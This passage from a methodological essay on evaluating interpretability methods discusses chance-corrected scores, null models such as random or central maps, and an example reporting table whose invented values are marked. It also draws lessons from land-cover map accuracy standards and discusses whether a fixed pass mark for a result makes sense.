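Method Y has the higher mean ratio because its small-target ratio of 4 dominates the average. Dividing each method's mean precision by the mean chance level instead gives 1.8 for X and 1.5 for Y, so X scores higher. Subtracting chance from precision gives the same result whether the averaging is done before or after, since the mean of the differences always equals the difference of the means.

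The difference from chance, the rescaled score and the ratio to chance all rank methods identically if the methods share one chance level and the correction comes after averaging. The choice matters for comparisons across datasets, thresholds or target sizes. The simplest safeguard is to print the raw score next to the chance level, so readers can compute whichever form they want. For a summary, the difference is the easiest to interpret, the rescaled score is useful when chance levels are moderate, and a ratio on its own is the worst option.

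### A model report

The table below reports both cuts of the example image, along with an imaginary benchmark of 200 images. The benchmark has 50 targets of 5 cells, 100 of 30 cells and 50 of 60 cells. Asterisks mark invented values, and the rest follow from the example.

| | Cut A | Cut B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule, fixed in advance | top 30% of cells | top 60% of cells |
| Hits, false alarms, misses, correct rejections | 20, 10, 10, 60 | 30, 30, 0, 40 |
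| Base rate (p) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Highlighted share (q) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Random cells: mean IoU (standard deviation) | 0.18 (0.05) | 0.25 (0.04) |
| Maps of other images: mean IoU (standard deviation) | 0.25 (0.12)* | 0.32 (0.09)* |
| Central blob: IoU | 0.30* | 0.38* |
| Mean lead over the blob, 200 images (95% interval) | 0.11 (0.08 to 0.14)* | 0.06 (0.04 to 0.08)* |
| Mean lead, 5-cell targets | 0.04* | 0.01* |
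| Mean lead, 30-cell targets | 0.16* | 0.07* |
| Mean lead, 60-cell targets | 0.08* | 0.09* |

The four counts come first because every thresholded score in the table can be calculated from them, including scores a later reader may prefer. For a single image, the counts can be recovered from p, q and IoU, because the share of cells that are hits is IoU × (p + q)/(1 + IoU). This formula doesn't work on averages over many images, so a benchmark should publish the four counts for each image. A total operating characteristic curve shows the counts at every threshold.

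Fixing the threshold rule in advance prevents researchers from picking the threshold that makes their method look best. If a benchmark does tune the threshold, it needs to do the same for the null maps.

A benchmark needs to report how the base rate and highlighted share vary across images, as well as their averages, because readers have to compute chance IoU for each image.

A benchmark should state which null model it used and report the mean and spread of that model's scores. In the table, Cut A's IoU is more than six standard deviations above the mean for random cells but only about two above the mean for maps made for other images, so "better than chance" could refer to either comparison. When the null scores are skewed, as they are for the random circuits in the particle-physics model, a percentile is more informative than the standard deviation.

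Reporting results by target size shows where a method's lead comes from. Cut B's rule has the larger lead only on 60-cell targets, where it highlights the right amount. On 5-cell targets, the highest possible IoU is 0.17 for Cut A's rule and 0.08 for Cut B's, so neither could have a large lead. Land-cover researchers have met the same problem with easy and hard areas. *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison of global surface-water maps in which every map was 98% to 100% accurate overall. Where errors were likely, such as along shorelines and river banks, accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, and differences between the maps became visible.

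A benchmark that deliberately includes many small targets has to weight its overall average if the average is to describe ordinary images. Stehman and Foody, in *Key Issues in Rigorous Accuracy Assessment of Land Cover Products*, give an example with four land-cover classes that cover very different areas but have equal numbers of checked pixels. Recall calculated from the raw counts is 70% for one class and 73% for another, but with the correct weights it is 91% for the first and 43% for the second.

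The uncertainty has to reflect the number of images, not the number of cells, because cells in the same image tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose maps of 200 images highlight 6,000 cells in total, with a precision of 0.60. If the cells were independent, the standard error would be 0.006. If precision has a standard deviation of 0.25 from image to image, the standard error is 0.018, almost three times as large. Stehman and Foody warn about the same mistake with clusters of neighbouring pixels. The usual solution is to resample whole images many times and recompute the method's lead over the null model each time, using the same images for both. For circuits, the unit to resample is the task or the model. If the circuits within each model resemble one another, an average over dozens of circuits from five language models is weak evidence about a sixth model.

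### What existing guidance asks for

Some benchmarks and toolkits already report a null model. Choe and colleagues use a central blob, Trędowicz and colleagues use a random map and a central map, and Mueller and colleagues use random circuits, as do Seth and colleagues.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a broader standard for the field. Researchers would state which behaviour they want to explain, on which inputs, what kinds of explanation they allowed and how they measured error. They would report how much error remains, how the result varies with seeds and datasets, and how it compares with explicit null models. If several circuits fit equally well, they would report the whole set instead of choosing one. They would also say whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. The proposal exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses. It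 does not specify how to report target size, which matters less for probes than for attribution maps.

Han and Kim report that medical imaging studies usually compare a map's overlap with the target's share of the image, if they compare it with anything. They recommend also reporting a chance level measured with random maps, an ablation with a control region, the reliability of that ablation, and how well overlap identifies the cases in which the model relies on the target. The last three concern the model's reliance on the region, which no correction for chance can measure. But the list leaves out the spread of the random maps, the raw score and the highlighted share. The last two would have settled the questions about Han and Kim's own ratios.

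Land-cover mapping has the most developed rules. Tyukavina and colleagues wrote theirs for the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites, which coordinates the work of space agencies. They ask for:

- the full table of matches and errors, as shares of the mapped area
- overall accuracy, plus precision and recall for each class
- a standard error or confidence interval for each of these
- a detailed description of how the researchers sampled and labelled the reference data, with the data made public

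F1 (Dice) should never appear without precision and recall, because it treats false alarms and misses as equally important and users may not.

These rules cover most of the model report but leave out the null model. The protocol strongly discourages kappa, and Stehman and Foody want the mapping community to stop correcting for chance. They concede that the correction "may have some value in assessing the performance of a classifier", which is closer to what an interpretability benchmark does. The land-cover rules are therefore a good guide to reporting errors and uncertainty, but not to deciding whether to include a chance level.

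### Can a result be good enough?

Pontius and colleagues reject the common practice of calling a result acceptable when its score passes a fixed cut-off. They call the notion that a result is acceptable or not "inherently unscientific". Researchers should choose a measure that answers a clear question and have no stake in the answer. A cut-off gives them a stake because a result on one side of it counts as a success.

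Many land-cover studies treat 85% accuracy as the standard for a good map. Stehman and Foody trace the figure to a 1971 paper on mapping broad types of land cover over large areas, where it had a clear justification. Later authors applied it to maps with other classes and purposes. Requiring a localisation score to be twice the chance level would be at least as arbitrary. If the target fills 60% of the image, chance precision is 60%, so even perfect localisation could not reach twice that level.

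But people who use maps have to decide whether to rely on them, and official bodies do set error limits. The Global Climate Observing System, which defines the data needed for climate monitoring, sets a maximum error of 25% or 35% for each class, depending on the product, and an ideal of 5%. According to Tyukavina and colleagues, most classes in the existing high-resolution global maps stay within the maximum, but only permanent snow and ice reaches the ideal.

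Tyukavina and colleagues also say that no single level of accuracy is acceptable for every purpose. An agency that sends officers to stop illegal logging needs a map with few false alarms, because each one wastes a trip. Someone using a map to decide where to sample for a rare kind of land change needs few misses but can tolerate more false alarms.

An attribution map's user can derive a cut-off in the same way. Suppose a doctor checks every region that a map highlights, and the benefit of checking a correct region is four times the harm of checking a false one. Checking is then worthwhile when precision is above 1/5. At Cut A's rates, precision is 0.67 on a 30-cell target, well above the cut-off, but 0.197 on a 5-cell target, just below it, even though the method's skill and the doctor's rule are the same. This calculation doesn't use the chance level, but the chance level shows whether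 an alternative that needs no map, such as always checking the centre, would do as well.

Stehman and Foody agree with Pontius and colleagues in opposing a universal standard, but they consider a target desirable if researchers choose it for a particular application before the analysis. Pontius and colleagues have a strong case against authors who declare their own results acceptable, especially in papers that introduce a new method, but a weaker one against a hospital that sets a limit based on its own costs. Most interpretability benchmarks are not designed for a specific user like the hospital, so they have no basis for a pass mark and should report the result without one.

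### Cost and the single leaderboard number

Tyukavina and colleagues recommend spending at least 30% of a mapping project's budget on checking accuracy. Much of that effort goes into collecting reference data, which an interpretability benchmark already has, so the remaining work is mostly computing. Some null models need almost no computing time. For example, a benchmark can reuse the maps it has already made for other images. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several controls for language models that take one run of the model or less, such as shuffling the labels or redrawing the weights of a single block. Twenty random draws are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05, because the smallest possible value is then 1/21.

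Other items take more computation. Redrawing all the weights means repeating the whole analysis, so 20 random networks and 1,000 images require 20,000 extra maps. Han and Kim say that their ablation test needs fewer forward passes than making the attribution map. This can't be true of Grad-CAM, which needs one forward and one backward pass. A single ablation with its control takes two forward passes, and their reliability check repeats it six times, but twelve passes per video is still practical for most models.

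A more serious obstacle is that people want one number to rank methods by. Tyukavina and colleagues accept F1 for this purpose, as long as any description of a map's accuracy also includes precision and recall. A leaderboard can similarly rank methods by one raw score and include the null models as entries. A random map, a central blob and a set of mismatched maps would each have a row, scored with the same software on the same images. This approach would not require people to agree on a correction formula first.

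If a paper has room for only a few items, the score of the strongest simple null model matters most, because without it a reader can't tell whether the method found anything. The base rate and highlighted share come next. They are trivial to compute, and they let readers work out the uniform chance level themselves and spot errors such as an impossible ratio. An interval over images comes third, but is essential when the lead over the null model is only a few points. Results by target size can be left out if the targets are all similar in size, but not if they range from a distant bird to a bus that fills the frame.
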